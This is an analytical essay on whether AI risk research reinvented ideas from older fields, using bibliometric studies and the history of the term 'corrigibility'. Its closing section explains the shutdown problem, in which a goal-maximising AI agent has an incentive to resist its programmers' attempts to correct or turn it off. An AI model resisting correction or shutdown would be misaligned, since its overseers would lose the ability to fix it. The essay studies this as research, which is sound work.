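# How AI risk research reinvented ideas from system safety, risk analysis, futures studies and science and technology studies

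## The disciplines involved and how to recognise a reinvention

AI risk research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, and most of it dates from about 2000 onwards. It includes technical AI safety, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and the part of existential risk studies that deals with AI. Many of its ideas closely resemble ideas in older disciplines that also study dangerous technology or the long-term future. AI researchers took some of these ideas from the older fields and seem to have reached others without knowing about the earlier work. In other cases, the fields only use the same word.

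The word "corrigibility" shows why a reinvention can be hard to recognise. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people who must decide about a technology before they know its effects should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, a quality he called "corrigibility". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, reviews this work and its relevance to responsible innovation today. In 2014 Nate Soares and colleagues circulated *Corrigibility*, a paper about AI systems that was formally published the next year. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which addresses the same problem, credits it with introducing the term. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a definition in which a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective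 intervention", even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. The shared word does not establish that Collingridge's quality of decisions and Soares's quality of machines are the same idea, or that anyone brought the idea from technology policy into AI research.

### Six fields

AI risk research studies how advanced systems might come to pursue the wrong goals, how to test them for dangerous abilities, and what developers and governments should do with the results. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The field has no founding journal, and for years its main outlets were books, institute reports and the discussion site LessWrong. Many machine learning researchers joined from the mid-2010s, and most technical work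 now appears as preprints, conference papers and company reports.

System safety grew out of the American missile programmes of the 1950s and early 1960s, whose weapons could fail in ways that checking each component separately did not catch. The US Department of Defense issued MIL-STD-882, a general standard for the discipline, in 1969. System safety engineers treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations, rather than of its individual parts. They write standards and hazard reports at least as often as articles, which appear in journals such as *Safety Science* and *Reliability Engineering & System Safety*.

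Risk analysts estimate how likely and how severe harms are, and judge which risks are tolerable. Nuclear power strongly shaped the discipline. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr published a paper in *Science* comparing the risks people accept voluntarily with those others impose on them. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that estimated the odds of reactor accidents by tracing chains of component failures. The Society for Risk Analysis was founded in 1980 and launched its journal, *Risk Analysis*, in 1981.

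Futures studies is the systematic study of possible futures through methods such as expert panels and scenarios. The RAND Corporation, an American think tank that worked mainly for the military, developed much of the method in the 1950s. The journal *Futures* began in 1968 and *Technological Forecasting* a year later. Governments and companies commission much of the work, so part of it never appears in a journal.

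Disaster studies is about how hazards become disasters through exposure, vulnerability and response. A flood kills few people if few live on the flood plain, or if the residents have warning and somewhere to go. Samuel Prince's 1920 study of the 1917 Halifax explosion was an early work in the field, and sociologists at Ohio State University set up the Disaster Research Center in 1963. Geographers and development researchers also joined the field, and the journal *Disasters* has been published since 1977.

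Science and technology studies (STS) is the social study of how people make, use and govern science and technology. One of its roots is the sociology of science. In the *Introduction* to a 1973 collection of papers by the American sociologist Robert Merton, Storer traced that specialty to several sources, including Merton's Harvard dissertation on seventeenth-century English science, and dated its rapid growth from the mid-1950s. Storer was already answering critics who held that nobody could explain the growth of science without studying its concepts, data and theories. Scholars who shared this view helped to form STS in the 1970s, with its own societies and with journals such as *Social Studies of Science*. Storer also found it odd that the sociology of science's own successes and failures are data for its further research. Most of the concepts for thinking about reinvention come from the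 sociology of science.

### Why the same idea turns up twice

Merton called independent discoveries of the same thing "multiples", whether they were made at nearly the same time or years apart. For example, many findings of the eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish stayed unknown after his death, and others made them again. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton's thought, quotes his 1961 claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to a problem, if one of them doesn't solve it, another will. A discovery made only once is therefore the exception that needs explaining.

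Two years later, Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) described his close study, with Elinor Barber, of 264 multiple discoveries. Of the 36 from before 1700, 92% had led to strenuous fights over priority, compared with 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century. Merton thought scientists might be coming to expect that others would make the same discoveries. He also pointed out that the theory of multiple discovery was itself a multiple discovery, since writers from Macaulay and Engels to Einstein had noticed the same thing, often without adding anything to it.

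The strongest version of the claim is hard to refute, because when a discovery has only one known author, it is always possible to say that others would have made it too if it hadn't been published so quickly. Merton was more careful, and said discoveries were inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had yet identified well. Historians seldom see the people who worked on a problem and failed to solve it. This section needs only the weaker claim that independent rediscovery is common, and that a researcher who repeats an older result need not be careless or dishonest.

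Publication does not prevent reinvention. Merton argued that a discovery does not become part of science merely because someone has made and printed it. It can go unnoticed among everything else in print, and then someone has to report it again. Repeated discoveries are therefore redundant but not always superfluous, because each one improves the chance that people who can use the idea will hear of it.

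Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described the loss more precisely in a 1986 essay, *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. If one group of papers reports that A affects B, and another reports that B affects C, anyone who read both groups could infer that A may affect C, but if nobody reads both, nobody makes the inference, even though both findings are in print.

Swanson's own example, published the same year, linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold or stress narrows the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes until they turn white and numb. One set of papers reported that fish oil made blood less viscous, platelets less likely to clump and vessels less likely to constrict. Another set reported that Raynaud's patients had unusually viscous blood, platelets that clumped easily and vessels that constricted too strongly. The two literatures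 rarely cited each other, but together they suggested that fish oil might treat Raynaud's, a hypothesis Swanson reached solely by reading. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) then reported a small double-blind trial in which 32 patients took either twelve fish-oil capsules a day or an olive-oil placebo. In support of Swanson's hypothesis, fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients with the primary form of the condition, though not for those whose Raynaud's accompanied another disease.

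The fish-oil case is strictly a missed combination, not a reinvention, because neither of Swanson's literatures held the whole idea. But both happen because people search the literature they know, using the words they know. Eugene Garfield built the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which, partly to address this problem. In *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, Garfield (2004) recalled that one stated goal of the index was to prevent or identify unwitting duplication, and that he often found examples by bibliographic coupling, which measures how similar two documents are by the references they share.

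Citations can also disappear because an idea has succeeded too well. It becomes so familiar that people use it without citing its source, and eventually without knowing who the source was. Merton called this obliteration by incorporation. In *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation*, McCain (2012) measured it for the "evolutionarily stable strategy", a concept from evolutionary biology that goes back to a few publications by John Maynard Smith. She collected 1,040 articles whose database records contained the phrase and checked whether their reference lists included Maynard Smith. The share that omitted him peaked at 62% in 2002. The share without a citation was lower when she checked the passages where the phrase occurred in the full text, because there she also counted citations to later papers by other people. A check of reference lists could therefore suggest, in some years, that most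 users of the concept owed Maynard Smith nothing, even though nobody doubts that the field got it from him.

### Four questions

To tell a reinvention from its lookalikes, one has to ask about dates, function, contact and ancestry.

Recognising a reinvention requires knowing which statement appeared first. This is usually easy to establish, but the older discipline did not always make the point first. Warnings about machines that nobody can correct in time were in print twenty years before Collingridge's 1980 book. The form of publication also matters. An internal hazard report from 1965 has priority over a public paper from 1975, but hardly anyone outside the project could have learned from the report.

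A practical way to check whether two ideas do the same job is to describe, without using their names, what problem each addresses, what sort of thing it applies to, and what it allows a person to do. Merton recounts that in 1956 the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin accused colleagues of selling old concepts under new terms. Sorokin blamed much of this on ignorance, often among people who had come from fields such as statistics. Identical words can also hide a difference between ideas. Two authors could each have found "corrigible" in a dictionary, since it is an ordinary English adjective. *ARCHES* gives its everyday sense for a person, someone capable of being "corrected, rectified, or reformed".

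A concept's purpose can also change within a single field. *Corrigibility Transformation* lists among the original requirements for corrigibility that a system should neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule against causing shutdown, on the ground that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage it. Anyone comparing the AI concept with Collingridge's therefore has to specify which version of the AI concept they mean.

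Evidence of contact between two fields helps distinguish borrowing from reinvention. It includes citations, acknowledgements, letters, shared employers, and people who trained in one field and moved to the other. Even the inventor may not know whether an idea was borrowed, because forgotten reading can return as a seemingly new idea, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. Merton gives the example of the statistician W. Allen Wallis, who wrote a 1956 textbook with Harry Roberts in which they numbered each table by its page. When an economist wrote to say that a 1932 handbook used the same system, Wallis replied that the handbook was almost certainly in his office, in a collection left by his predecessor. He could not recall ever opening it, but he might have looked at it once, forgotten it, and thought of the numbering "fresh" when he needed it. People can also forget their own work. The physiologist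 Otto Loewi woke in the night with the idea for a famous experiment on nerve transmission, and learned years later from a former student that he had set out its basic idea in full eighteen years before that night.

Both fields may have drawn on a common source. For ideas about AI, the most likely candidate is the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) started from checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat their programmer after ten to twenty hours of play. He argued that such machines take steps that their designers no longer follow, and take them faster than a person can react.

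From this he drew two dangers. The first is that the machine may have the wrong purpose. A program that learned war from war games might adopt a policy that wins on points but destroys the country, if the rules for victory differ from what the country wants. He advised checking, before starting a machine that nobody can stop in time, that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one its users have in mind and not "a colorful imitation of it". The second danger is that people lose the power to correct the machine. Wiener compared this with ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles work but the patient gets no feedback about their position and falls over. An operator may likewise have a working switch but not know when to use it. The owner of a bottle factory set to maximum output could go bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

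Wiener had already outlined much of AI risk research and some of the worry behind Collingridge's corrigibility. Both may therefore have drawn on Wiener, but proving it would require showing that both sides had read him, or had read people who had, and that the specific detail they share is already in his work. A general warning about literal-minded servants is not enough, since it is far older than cybernetics, and Wiener himself took it from the sorcerer's apprentice, "The Monkey's Paw" and the *Arabian Nights*. If two fields agree on an exact procedure and their common source contains only a moral, that source does not explain why they agree on the procedure.

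### Four verdicts

| Verdict | What the evidence has to show | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvention | The other field published first, the two ideas do the same job, and a search finds neither contact nor a shared source that already held the idea | A letter, reading list or colleague that links the later authors to the earlier work |
| Borrowing | The later authors knew the idea and took it, with or without full credit | Proof that they met the earlier work only after they had their own version |
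| Common descent | Both fields got the idea from the same earlier source | Proof that one side never had access to the source, or that the source lacks the part they share |
| Surface resemblance | The two share a word or an outline but solve different problems | A demonstration that one idea can do the other's work |

Some cases will not fit one row. Researchers may borrow a method but reinvent the reason for it, or coin their own word for something they learned elsewhere. Cryptomnesia, in which a person unknowingly reuses an idea learned from someone else, falls between reinvention and borrowing. If records show that an author probably saw the earlier work but the author does not remember it, the case should stay open.

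A single letter can establish that later authors had contact with the earlier work, but no search can completely rule it out, so a finding of reinvention is always a judgement of probability. The finding is stronger where the later authors worked hard on the problem but missed refinements already in the older literature, because people who have read a solution do not usually repeat the mistakes of its early versions.

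A missing citation proves very little, because a reference list doesn't show why a work was left out. Authors may never have heard of the work, or may have read it and prefer not to mention it. They also omit the original when they learned its content from a textbook, or when the idea has become common knowledge, as many of the biologists in McCain's sample did with Maynard Smith. Two fields that both draw on Wiener's work have no need to cite each other, nor do two fields that share only a word.

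A citation does not prove borrowing either. Freud had already worked out an interpretation of Michelangelo's *Moses* when he found a short 1863 book by Watkiss Lloyd that anticipated much of it. According to Merton, Freud first regretted losing priority, then enjoyed the confirmation, and he cited Lloyd in his essay. A reader who saw only the citation would conclude that Freud had learned the idea from Lloyd.

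## What publication data show about the separation

Thousands of reference lists can show whether two groups of researchers read the same work, though a single missing citation proves little. Bibliometrics, the measurement of a literature through its references, authors and publication venues, offers two standard ways to check this. One compares what documents cite, and the other looks at who writes with whom. Researchers have applied both to parts of AI risk research and found that the field is partly closed off, but none of them measured how much it draws on system safety, risk analysis or futures studies.

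### Counting shared references

The simplest version of bibliographic coupling, the measure Garfield used to spot duplicated work, is full counting, which gives a pair of documents one point for every reference they share. Works that everybody cites therefore have a lot of influence on the result. *Constructing bibliometric networks* (Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck, 2016) proposed fractional counting, which gives every citation the same total weight. If n papers cite a work, each of them shares that reference with n − 1 others, and each of those links gets a weight of 1/(n − 1).

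In an invented example, paper A is about AI alignment, paper B about AI policy and paper C about reactor accidents. All three cite a popular book on risk, but only A and B cite a little-known article on machine goals. The papers share no other references. Three papers cite the book, so it adds 1/(3 − 1) = 0.5 to every pair. Two cite the article, so it adds 1/(2 − 1) = 1 to the pair A and B.

| Pair (invented) | Shared references | Full counting | Fractional counting |
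|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Book, article | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| A and C | Book | 1 | 0.5 |
| B and C | Book | 1 | 0.5 |

A's link to B is twice as strong as its link to C under full counting, and three times as strong under fractional counting. A paper's total link strength is the sum of its links. Under fractional counting, this is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 for A and for B, and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for C, and it always equals the number of the paper's references that at least one other paper in the set also cites.

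Supporters of fractional counting argue that a widely cited review article covers many topics only loosely related to any one paper that cites it, so a little-cited article on the paper's own narrow subject is a better clue to what the paper is about. Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues accept that some references are more informative than others, but see no reason to expect the most cited ones to be the most informative.

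Coupling is poorly suited to studying reinvention because it doesn't reliably show who learned from past work. A reactor study from 1975 can cite only work that existed in 1975, while an AI paper from 2020 mostly cites recent work. The two will share few references even if the later author read the earlier study closely and cited it. Coupling is better at showing which present-day researchers read the same things.

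### A map of existential risk research

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) used coupling with fractional counting in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, the first systematic bibliometric study of the field. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly publications, for "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk". The first term usually means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent catastrophe of similar size, and the second the risk that a large share of humanity dies or suffers a severe loss of well-being. The search returned 3,437 documents. Yearly output grew from about ten in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

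They then discarded documents that shared no references with the main group, clusters of five documents or fewer, and documents with a total link strength below two. They read titles and abstracts and dropped clusters on unrelated subjects, such as the "existential risk" an illness poses to one patient. The ten remaining clusters contain 1,105 documents and cover the field's foundations, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnology. About a quarter of each year's publications focus on AI.

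The link-strength threshold tends to remove some of the documents that show contact between fields, which a student of reinvention would want to see. In the invented example, it would have removed paper C, the reactor study, which shares only one reference with the others. Documents on the border between two fields will often share similarly few references with other documents.

Roughly half of the original documents shared almost no references with the main group, but this is weak evidence of isolation. Some of the documents used "existential risk" in another sense. Jehn and colleagues also warn that OpenAlex has missing or incorrect reference lists, and when they checked the excluded documents by hand, they found works central to the field, including the introductory collection *The Era of Global Risk* and Joseph Carlsmith's assessment of existential risk from AI. An introduction to existential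 risk very probably cites works that others writing on the subject cite, so gaps in the catalogue are the likelier reason for its exclusion.

The lack of a nuclear war cluster is more informative. Scholars have studied nuclear war for about as long as human-caused climate change, yet most of their research on it has no bibliometric connection to the existential risk literature. Jehn and colleagues suggest that nuclear war research was a distinct field with its own community long before anyone studied existential risk under that name. They offer a similar explanation for the scarcity of work on ecological collapse, and note that catastrophes discussed mainly in the past two decades, such as AI catastrophes, are more likely to be connected to existential risk research. If they are right, the existential risk literature connected least well to some of the subjects that already had experts.

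Climate change is a partial exception, since its cluster has fairly even links to all the others. But most of its documents are by existential risk researchers writing about the climate, with fewer by climate scientists writing about global catastrophe.

The choice of search terms could also produce this pattern. One of Jehn's own papers, on seaweed as a food source after a nuclear war, is missing from the data because it uses neither phrase. A nuclear scholar who knows the existential risk literature well but uses other words would be missing too. The problem is worse for older work. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and "global catastrophic risk" came into use with a book published in 2008, so neither the 1975 reactor study nor Collingridge's 1980 book could have used these terms in their later sense. The search therefore omits nearly everything that AI risk researchers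 might have reinvented, and the resulting map mainly shows how the newer papers connect to one another.

No journal serves the whole field. *Futures* and *AI & Society* are both among the most common outlets, but Jehn and colleagues found *Futures* only in the foundations cluster, and *AI & Society* only in the clusters on AI and on reasoning about risk. *Futures* is one of the oldest journals of futures studies, so the people who worked out the general theory of existential risk were publishing alongside futures scholars, while those who wrote about AI mostly published elsewhere. This makes it harder to assume that existential risk researchers had never come across futures studies, although sharing a journal doesn't prove that anyone read the neighbouring articles.

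The review concludes that the field is "partially isolated" and recommends more connections to existing research, such as research on nuclear war.

### Research that bypassed the journals

Catalogues such as OpenAlex also miss much of what AI risk researchers wrote. For years many of these researchers published on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, and forum posts do not appear in scholarly search engines. In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) tried to collect this literature and gathered 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv, about three posts for every paper. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv.

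Jehn's review cites this as evidence that only a small fraction of AI research of this kind appeared in traditional academic channels, but the data don't support so strong a claim. Kirchner and colleagues also trained a classifier to find more alignment research on arXiv, which added 4,621 papers. With those included, there are about two and a half preprints for every forum post, so the result depends heavily on how broadly one defines alignment. Their breakdown of sources also has no category for journals or conferences. Many machine learning researchers post a paper as a preprint before presenting it at a conference, and the breakdown would count such a paper only as a preprint.

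The numbers are from 2022 and describe an earlier stage of the field, but they are still relevant to reinvention because they cover the years in which alignment researchers formed many of their main concepts. If a forum author linked to a system safety textbook or mentioned it in a comment, no citation index would have recorded it. A safety engineer who searched an index for work on machines that resist shutdown would not have found the forum posts either.

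### Who writes with whom

Co-authorship networks provide a second kind of evidence. Each researcher is a point, and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. A common measure of homophily, the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves, is the share of lines that join two members of the same group.

This share means little unless it is compared with the share expected from random pairing. If two groups are the same size and everyone picks partners at random, half of all lines will join members of the same group. If one group makes up 90% of the researchers, random choice still gives 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%.

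Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, applied this method to AI safety and AI ethics. They use "AI ethics" to mean research on present harms such as bias, discrimination and surveillance. This research draws partly on STS, so their study has some indirect relevance to that older discipline.

The researchers started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety or ethics. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, kept the papers that matched at least one, and had a language model remove those not mainly about either subject. This left 6,442 papers. A paper with keywords from only one list counted as purely safety or purely ethics, and the 9.5% with keywords from both counted as mixed. They labelled authors in the same way, using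 the keywords from all their papers, and restricted the author network to the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

In that network, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers from the same community. To test whether chance could explain this, Roytburg and Miller used two null models, which are randomised versions of the network that show what chance alone would produce. One shuffles the safety and ethics labels among the authors but keeps every collaboration in place, and the other randomly rewires the collaborations but keeps each author's number of ties. The observed homophily was well above what either model produced. Roytburg and Miller do not report the chance values, but two communities of about equal size would give roughly 50%.

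Part of the 83.1% nevertheless comes from the labelling. Two people who write a safety paper together both receive its safety keywords, so they tend to get the same label regardless of whom they prefer to work with. Someone whose papers are all purely safety can never have written with someone whose papers are all purely ethics. Shuffling the labels removes this link, so the comparison with the shuffled network overstates people's preference for their own community. Some real preference probably remains, but its size is uncertain.

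For their second headline result, Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and counted how many of these chains ran through a small, well-connected elite. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the table behind that figure counts authors, not papers.

| Share of safety–ethics chains running through | Observed | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
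|---|---|---|---|
| The best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The shuffled column weakens this finding considerably. When the labels are random, the top 5% still account for 86.4% of the chains, less than two percentage points below the observed figure. A few prolific people are on most of the paths in this network however it is divided, and the division between safety and ethics adds very little to that concentration. The apparent fragility of the links has a similar explanation, since removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the top 1%'s share to zero in both null models as well as in the observed network.

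The results on distance are more persuasive. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% expected from random labels. But the two communities still don't look completely separate. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers could reach each other within five steps, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within reach of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. The share was highest for pairs of safety researchers, at 23.6%. About half (51%) of the authors in the network had used keywords from both lists.

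These results depend on how well the keywords separate the fields. On a test set of 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller sorted by hand, the safety list wrongly flagged 41.3% and the ethics list 56%, so they added the language model. It matched each of two human annotators on more than 90% of 120 decisions. But the model was used only to filter papers, and keyword counts still determined whether a paper was labeled safety, ethics or mixed. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a single phrase could cause a paper to be labeled mixed.

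The study is even more limited as evidence about the older disciplines. Its twelve conferences include no venue for safety engineering or risk analysis, and Roytburg and Miller instructed the language model to reject papers on traditional software engineering topics that are not specific to AI. A system safety paper would have had trouble getting into the data even if it had been presented at one of these conferences. They also say that co-authorship measures social and institutional separation, which does not necessarily stop ideas from crossing. An AI researcher can, for example, learn from a safety engineer's textbook without working with the engineer.

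### Two reviews that disagree

Reading the papers gives a fuller picture than counting them, but two teams that did so came to nearly opposite conclusions.

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched the scholarly indexes Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following citations from eleven influential works, and kept 383 of nearly 2,800 candidates after screening. Words that appeared together in titles and abstracts formed four clusters: the human and social motives for safety, safe reinforcement learning (training systems by trial and error within set limits), supervised learning, and adversarial attacks, in which someone alters a system's input to make it fail.

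They saw each cluster as a continuation of older safety practice. For example, research on keeping a learning agent within limits resembles control theory, and research on classifiers that tolerate noisy data resembles reliability engineering. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of earlier work on technological and system safety.

That conclusion may be right, but the evidence for it is a similarity between themes. The themes could be similar because researchers borrowed from reliability engineering, or because they had to solve the same problems and had never heard of that field. To find out which, one would have to check what the 383 papers cite.

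The review also covers a much broader literature than AI risk research. Its largest group of papers deals with noise and outliers in data, and its word map includes collision avoidance, smart grids and food safety. Many engineers who work on such problems probably know the safety literature of their industry. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the research on advanced AI appeared. Their search also ended in November 2023.

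In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked at a narrower set of papers. They searched the same two indexes for work on AI as an existential or catastrophic risk, or on uncontrollable AI. The search returned 233 results, or 188 without duplicates. After screening the abstracts, they read 110 papers in full, and 81 met their criteria. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

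They describe a literature that has few interdisciplinary papers and treats AI development as separate from investment, chip supply, institutions and politics. It mostly lacked lessons from history and results from other disciplines. They name a few exceptions, including a paper by David Thorstad on the physical and economic limits to rapid growth in machine intelligence, and one by Leggett that compares uncontrolled AI with the corporate market economy.

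This study bears more directly on reinvention, since the 81 papers are about the dangers that AI risk researchers study, but it is a critical reading and not a count. Bareis and colleagues use approaches from STS and technology assessment, and they argue that attention to existential risk distracts from present harms. Readers with different sympathies might have judged the same papers less insular. Bareis and colleagues also call the omissions "strategic ignorance", which suggests that they served a purpose. Missing references can't establish a motive, and researchers would reinvent ideas only if they really didn't know the other disciplines' work.

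The two reviews disagree less than they appear to, and their descriptions can both be accurate. A broad search finds engineers making today's systems more reliable, whose concerns resemble those of other engineers, while a narrow search finds writers on catastrophe who make little use of other disciplines. The description from the narrow search applies to more of the ideas whose origins are in dispute.

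### A direct count of citations

Searches of preprints and the wider web found no study that counts how often AI safety papers cite work from system safety, risk analysis and futures studies, which would be the obvious test of the separation. Among the closest studies, *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety* covers publications in Scopus from 1995 to June 2025 and finds that computer science, engineering and mathematics dominate, but one cannot tell from a broad label such as "engineering" whether the papers cite safety engineers. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses citations, but only to map research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning.

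Some AI safety publications do cite the system safety literature, though nobody knows whether they are typical. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes a passage on system safety engineering that cites work from that field. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response from the system safety side, calls the passage encouraging but argues that a narrower, technical understanding of safety still dominates AI safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites the system safety researcher Nancy Leveson, several industrial safety standards and NASA's handbook on risk management.

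A convincing study would need documents from both AI risk research and the older disciplines. The AI risk collection should include preprints, company reports and forum posts as well as articles, and people should select them by subject rather than by a single search phrase. For the older disciplines, journals such as *Safety Science*, *Risk Analysis* and *Futures* are a reasonable start, but the collection should also include system safety standards and textbooks. The study would also need a comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers from the same years and types of venue, with reference lists of similar length. Without one, a low count of citations to risk journals might show only that computer scientists in general seldom cite them.

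The researchers would then count direct citations in both directions for each year. These counts would include a 2020 paper's citation of a 1975 report even if the two had no references in common, a link that coupling would miss.

Raw counts would still mislead, since a small discipline attracts few citations from anyone. The remedy is to divide the observed number of citations by the number one would expect from the discipline's size:

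expected citations = references made by the AI collection × share of all references that go to the older discipline

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI risk papers contain 40,000 references and that 0.2% of all references in the scholarly literature go to risk analysis. The expected number of references to risk analysis is then 40,000 × 0.002 = 80. If the AI risk papers actually cite it 20 times, the ratio of actual to expected references is 20/80 = 0.25. If the matched machine learning papers, also with 40,000 references, cite it 10 times, their ratio is 0.125. AI risk researchers would then be citing risk analysis a quarter as often as scholars in general, but twice as often as their closest colleagues in machine learning. A shuffling test like Roytburg and Miller's could show whether the difference between the two groups of papers is larger than chance would produce.

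Someone would also have to read a sample of the citing passages to separate papers that use an older idea from those that only mention it. The same reading would reveal ideas that have become so familiar that papers use them without citing the source, which is known as obliteration by incorporation.

The yearly breakdown matters most for judging reinvention. The three documents known to cite or discuss system safety date from 2025 and 2026, long after AI researchers had begun writing about corrigibility and alignment. A rise in citations during those years would show that the fields are now in contact, but not what earlier researchers had read. The count from before about 2016 is the most relevant to that question, but it is also the hardest to obtain because so much of the early writing appeared on forums and in institute reports that citation indexes do not cover.

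## Corrigibility: one word coined twice

Nobody has counted what AI risk researchers cited before 2016, but one can read the documents behind a single idea. Corrigibility suits this approach because its record is unusually complete. It includes Collingridge's 1980 argument, the short paper that brought the term into AI research, and the message in which someone first suggested the word for machines.

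### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge reasoned that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know what those effects are and still be able to change the technology. He thought both conditions seldom hold at once, a problem he called the dilemma of control. A young technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its effects to justify controlling it. By the time the harm is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

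Collingridge's example was the car, which the philosopher Croy (1996) discusses in detail in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers and governments could easily have altered how cars were built and used, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution, leaded petrol or what the car would do to social life. Today everyone can see these effects, but they are very hard to change. The main reason is what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many others. People also become attached to a technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, emphasises the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

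Collingridge thought better forecasting could not solve this problem, for a reason that comes from decision theory. Someone who decides under risk can list the possible outcomes, give each a probability, and choose the option with the best expected result. This method fails under ignorance, when the possible outcomes can't all be listed. A planner in 1908, for example, would not have listed lead poisoning from exhaust fumes at all. Collingridge followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that nobody can show in advance that a decision is right, and concluded that the sensible course is to expect mistakes and make them easy to find and fix.

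Collingridge called a decision highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only minor damage that they can undo quickly and cheaply. He gave two other pieces of advice that he considered equivalent: choosing systems that are easy to control, and keeping future options open. He also recommended technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that a wrong choice, once found and remedied, makes "little difference to the final pay-off". When nobody knows what a remedy would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because there is less to lose by abandoning them.

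Genus and Stirling describe how Collingridge applied this to electricity supply. Planners who fear shortages forecast demand generously and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust by using more electricity, which seems to confirm the forecast. He called this the hedging circle. Planners caught in it consider only the harm of having too little power, so they always think it safer to risk building one large station too many.

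Invented numbers can illustrate what Collingridge wanted planners to consider. Suppose they expect demand to grow by 1,000 megawatts over ten years. They can build one large station that takes the whole decade, or start a 100-megawatt station every year. If demand grows by only 300 megawatts, the large station leaves them with 700 megawatts they don't need, or with a half-finished building. With the small stations, they can stop after the third. But if the forecast was right, the small stations will probably have cost more per megawatt, because they lack the large station's economies of scale. Collingridge accepted this, writing that corrigibility, control and flexibility usually come at a high price.

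Croy thought this admission damaged the whole argument. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either, so a developer could not have known how much corrigibility to buy. The mistakes might turn out to be trivial or rare, and in a race to cure a disease, a less flexible plan might be better. Collingridge replied in a 1982 book that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system alone, without predicting how it will interact with the world. This seems right for ranking options, since planners know from the start how long a power station takes to build and how large it is. But they still can't work out from this how much extra to pay for the more flexible option, so Croy's objection about cost stands.

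The dilemma is also less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant, so regulators need not wait decades to understand it. The article also defends the safety record of nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the clearest case of his dilemma. Collingridge never thought the problem insoluble. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) notes that he criticised the dilemma and proposed ways to keep a technology controllable.

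### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, started from a different worry. Programmers who find a bug in an ordinary program stop it and rewrite it, but a sufficiently capable AI system might be able to prevent that, and it would have a reason to. Suppose an agent chooses whatever action it expects to score best on a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. If the programmers replace that function, the agent will stop pursuing the old one, and the future will probably score worse by the old standard. The agent therefore has an incentive to resist the change, even if it has no fear of death and understands that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

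Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must also not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the fault, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

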